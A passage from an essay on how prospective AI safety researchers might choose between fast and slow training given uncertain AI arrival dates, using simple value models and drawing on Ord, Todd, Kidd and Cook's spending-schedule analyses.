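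The ranking of the two pure routes has reversed because a logarithm measures proportions. Fast trainees have produced two and a half times as much as slow ones by year 3, which counts for more than having produced half as much by year 20. At the best mixture, one extra unit of research is worth 3.7 times as much if AI arrives in year 3 as in year 8, and a third as much if it arrives in year 20. These ratios are close to tlevin's 3, 1 and one third. The logarithm therefore already includes most of the extra value research has when little has been done, so applying tlevin's multipliers as well would count much of that value twice and make training everyone fast the best choice.

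The result depends heavily on how productive slow training makes people. The next table changes only that number.

| Slow trainee's yearly output after training | Expected units (fast: 5.1) | With leverage (fast: 4.35) | Best share training fast, with logarithmic value | Gain over the better single route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 100% | None |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 77% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 44% | 6% |

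If slow training only doubles a person's yearly output compared with fast training, nobody in the cohort should choose it, even though it produces more expected units. If it more than triples yearly output, over half of them should. The evidence on training is too weak to show which row is most accurate, so an adviser who recommends a particular split is mostly guessing about the productivity ramp.

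Returns may increase at first rather than diminish. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the chance of a good outcome as an S-shaped function of how well prepared people are when AI arrives. At the bottom of the S, each extra unit of preparation adds more than the one before. A field in that position could waste its effort by preparing a little for every arrival date, when concentrating on one could bring it to the steep part of the curve.

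Even so, they find that a funder who expects AI soon should rarely save money in case it comes late. Saving makes sense only if the chance of success is low now, a few decades of preparation could raise it steeply, and the discount rate is low. Influence over AI developers must also either stay affordable or not matter much. A student who wants to bet on late arrival because early arrival looks hopeless needs similar assumptions.

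### A small cohort in a large field

The logarithm in the last example applied to the cohort's own output, as if nobody else did any safety research. For a programme with ten places in a field of a thousand people, the value of extra research depends almost entirely on what everyone else produces. If the others produce *B* units by the time AI arrives and the cohort adds a much smaller amount *x*, then

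ln(B + x) ≈ ln(B) + x/B

The cohort contributes x/B, which is proportional to x, so its tenth trainee adds almost exactly as much as its first. All ten should therefore take whichever route has the higher expected value of x/B.

Whether fast or slow training is better depends on what the rest of the field chooses. Suppose 990 other people are choosing between the two routes. If 90% of them train fast, slow training is worth 5% more to a newcomer. If only half of them do, fast training is worth 11% more. Ten newcomers would not change the field's mixture enough in either case for the last to choose differently from the first.

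Most people in the field are already working, and growth in their output matters more than the mixture of newcomers. If the rest of the field produces the same amount every year, slow training is worth 13% more than fast training. If its output grows by 25% a year, the rate Kidd gave for the number of researchers, fast training is worth nearly 40% more than slow training, because later work is added to a much larger total. Fast training is still worth 16% more if that growth stops after eight years.

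A small programme can still have good reasons to support both routes. Different routes may suit different applicants, or one route may have too few supervisors. One commenter on Kidd's post also noted that the plan with the greatest impact might be to join or build a team, and a team may need both someone who can run experiments now and someone with deeper training. But these are reasons to match each person to a route, not to spread ten similar people across arrival dates for balance.

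Ord's advice in his interview with Wiblin fits this. Governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but individuals can specialise. People who can achieve something now should keep doing so. Those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to reach a position of influence over a decade, shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

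### Whether the field leans too far towards early arrival

Whether a newcomer should help fill a gap depends on where the gap is, and Ord suspects it is in preparation for late arrival. In his essay for Forethought, he recommends that governments and academics hedge more against early arrival, giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people already working on the AI transition hedge strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

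Ord's argument rests partly on how different the world might be by 2035. The leading AI companies could have changed, China could have caught up in chipmaking, and mass unemployment could have made voters want to slow AI down. People should therefore be more open to plans that wouldn't work today, and less keen on plans that depend on who is in charge now. For a trainee, this counts against spending five years learning how one company builds its models, and in favour of learning skills that would still be useful after a change of technology or government.

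The other part is about growth. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. AI governance was barely an idea when Ord first heard of it ten years ago, and its researchers now advise governments. The results of five years' work on either would have looked modest compared with what came later. But very few training decisions lead to anything on that scale, so these examples apply much better to the founder of a new field than to a typical PhD student.

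Ord objects in particular to telling everyone to do only work that pays off within a year. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the transcript of the same interview, he gives the example of someone in another profession who would need a year to learn AI policy. That person may well be right to switch, but the rule would stop them. Wiblin says he has not heard anyone go quite that far. Ord thinks some people who say such things may really mean that too many projects take too long, which he accepts might be true.

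The opposing view is that the field should put most of its effort into preparing for early arrival. Replying to Lawsen's post on PhDs, Todd imagined someone who gives equal probability to arrival within ten years, a medium timeline and a longer one. Because the community can achieve more if AI comes soon, Todd suggested it might be best to divide people roughly 70%, 15% and 15% between the three. Some people would still spend years building skills, but fewer than usual. Todd stressed that the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

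If each group's work helps only in its own scenario and returns are logarithmic, the best share for each scenario is proportional to its probability times its leverage. With equal probabilities, the 70-15-15 split therefore implies that work has 70/15, or about 4.7, times as much leverage if AI comes within ten years as in either other scenario. If value instead rises with the square root of the work, the best shares are proportional to the square of that product, and the same split implies a ratio of only about 2.2. With logarithmic returns, tlevin's multipliers would give shares of 69%, 23% and 8%.

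Todd's first group is not the same as the people who should train fast, because "within ten years" covers both year 3 and year 8 in the earlier example, and slow trainees do better in year 8. Many people could prepare for arrival within ten years by taking a master's degree or a short PhD, but far fewer could if most of the chance of early arrival falls in the next three years.

Ord and Todd could both be right, because Todd describes the best division of people and Ord worries about the present one. Suppose the best division is 70% on early arrival and 15% on each of the other two groups, but the present one is 90% and 5% each. With logarithmic returns, an extra person is nearly four times as valuable in either of the smaller groups as in the early-arrival group. If only 50% of the field works on early arrival, an extra person is more valuable there. Neither Ord nor Todd counts the people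 in each group, and a count would help resolve the question more than further argument about leverage.

The count would also depend on what qualifies as preparing for early arrival. One commenter on the essay for Forethought disputes that the field hedges well, arguing that it puts too much effort into alignment, which is unlikely to succeed if time is short, and too little into delaying powerful AI. The commenter had also seen almost no research on how to solve other AI problems if AI came soon. A one-year fellowship might therefore do little to prepare for early arrival if its graduates spend the next five years on research that needs a decade to matter.

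Mistakes in the two directions may also differ in how easy they are to correct. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI takes longer, but Forethought's note on leverage says that some preparation for late arrival can't be postponed without loss. On the staged route in the earlier example, someone who postpones five years of slow training until the end of year 3 loses 3 of the 23.5 units they would have produced by year 20, but more than half of the 5.5 they would have produced by year 8.

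In the interview, Ord accepted most of Greenblatt's case for short timelines but thought it applied to some people more than others. It is strong for an AI safety theorist, who is more likely to drift in an unproductive direction when the deadline is distant, and weaker for someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035.

### Regret is a poor guide

Some people avoid slow plans because they imagine how they would feel if AI arrived halfway through. Ord lists this among common mistakes about timelines, because it means choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. He says, "There's no textbook on rationality that says that's how we should make our decisions." His example is an author who has finished a manuscript after three and a half years and is waiting for the publisher when transformative AI arrives. The author would feel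 terrible, but writing the book could still have been the right decision.

Comparing the two training routes shows why this feeling is misleading. If AI arrives in year 3, a slow trainee is 0.9 units behind a fast one and knows why. If it arrives in year 20, a fast trainee is 11.8 units behind, 13 times as much, but never visibly failed on any particular day. The fast trainee's loss is still larger after applying tlevin's leverage, at 3.9 units compared with 2.7. Someone who wanted to limit their largest possible loss would therefore choose slow training, but people tend to avoid the loss that is easiest to picture.

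This doesn't make slow training the right choice, since a sensible comparison also uses the probabilities. When it includes both the probabilities and leverage, the two routes are almost equal. But a student who rejects a PhD only because they would feel foolish if AI arrived in its third year has not yet considered how likely that is.

Feelings can still affect how well a plan works. A commenter on Kidd's post imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact if AI came late but thought early arrival seven times as likely. Under Kidd's rule, that person should prepare for late arrival, by a margin of 8 to 7. The commenter thought that spending years preparing for a future they didn't expect could be so uncomfortable that it became counterproductive. If the discomfort reduced their output by more than an eighth, preparing for early arrival would be better. The estimate of output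 should therefore include the effect of this discomfort, but not the embarrassment of having guessed wrong.

### What a better forecast is worth

A student could also delay the choice and try to improve the forecast first. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a better forecast would help a funder. In the model, the funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI development and how much to save. Savings grow, extra spending brings diminishing returns, and the funder aims to maximise the probability that AI goes well, with a discount for other things that could go wrong first.

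Cook compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium forecast from Metaculus (median 2039). The table shows the discounted probability of success when the funder follows the spending plan that is best for the right forecast or the wrong one.

| Correct forecast | Plan for the wrong forecast | Plan for the right forecast | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
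| Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

In the summary, Cook reports gains of 40% and 20% for these large updates, with the 40% for a funder who moves from the medium forecast to the short one. In the worked example, the larger gain is for moving from the short forecast to the medium one. Cook also says in the discussion that people who are confident in short timelines but mistaken gain the most, so the summary probably swaps the two figures.

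In a second version of the model, which is closer to a decision about training, a person or team can use each year either to build capacity, for example by training or hiring, or to spend it on work that directly reduces the risk. Correcting a mistaken belief in the medium forecast raises the probability of success by 18%, and correcting a mistaken belief in the short forecast raises it by 45%. The second mistake is worse because people who use up their capacity too early give up years of growth.

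In both versions, changing the probability of the short forecast by less than 10 percentage points hardly improves the result, and even moving between 40% and 60% makes little difference. A probability of 75% on the short forecast gives a median arrival date of 2028, and 25% gives 2033. These results come from Cook's guesses about how spending works, and a funder can adjust a budget gradually, unlike a student choosing between two courses.

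A choice between two routes gives a similar result, however, because a small update can change the decision only when the routes are nearly equal in value. In the earlier example with leverage, someone who raises the chance of arrival in year 3 from 40% to 50% should switch from slow to fast training, but switching improves their expected result by only 6%. If they raise the chance from 10% to 80% instead, switching improves it by about 63%.

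This gives a rough limit on how long to spend studying forecasts. If the median arrival date is five years away, a month's delay reduces a career's expected value by about 1.1%. A month of study is worth it only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of leading to a switch worth 6%, or about a 2% chance of leading to one worth 63%. A beginner who has never read the case for the other side's timelines might meet the second condition, but someone who follows every new forecast probably won't meet either.

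Cook also found that the community was spending less than even the medium forecast justified, so extra spending made sense whichever forecast was right. A student may be in a similar position because, as Kidd noted, the best plans for different dates may begin with the same steps. If both routes start with six months of supervised research, the student can begin before deciding which forecast to believe, and will have better evidence about their own ability by the time the routes separate.
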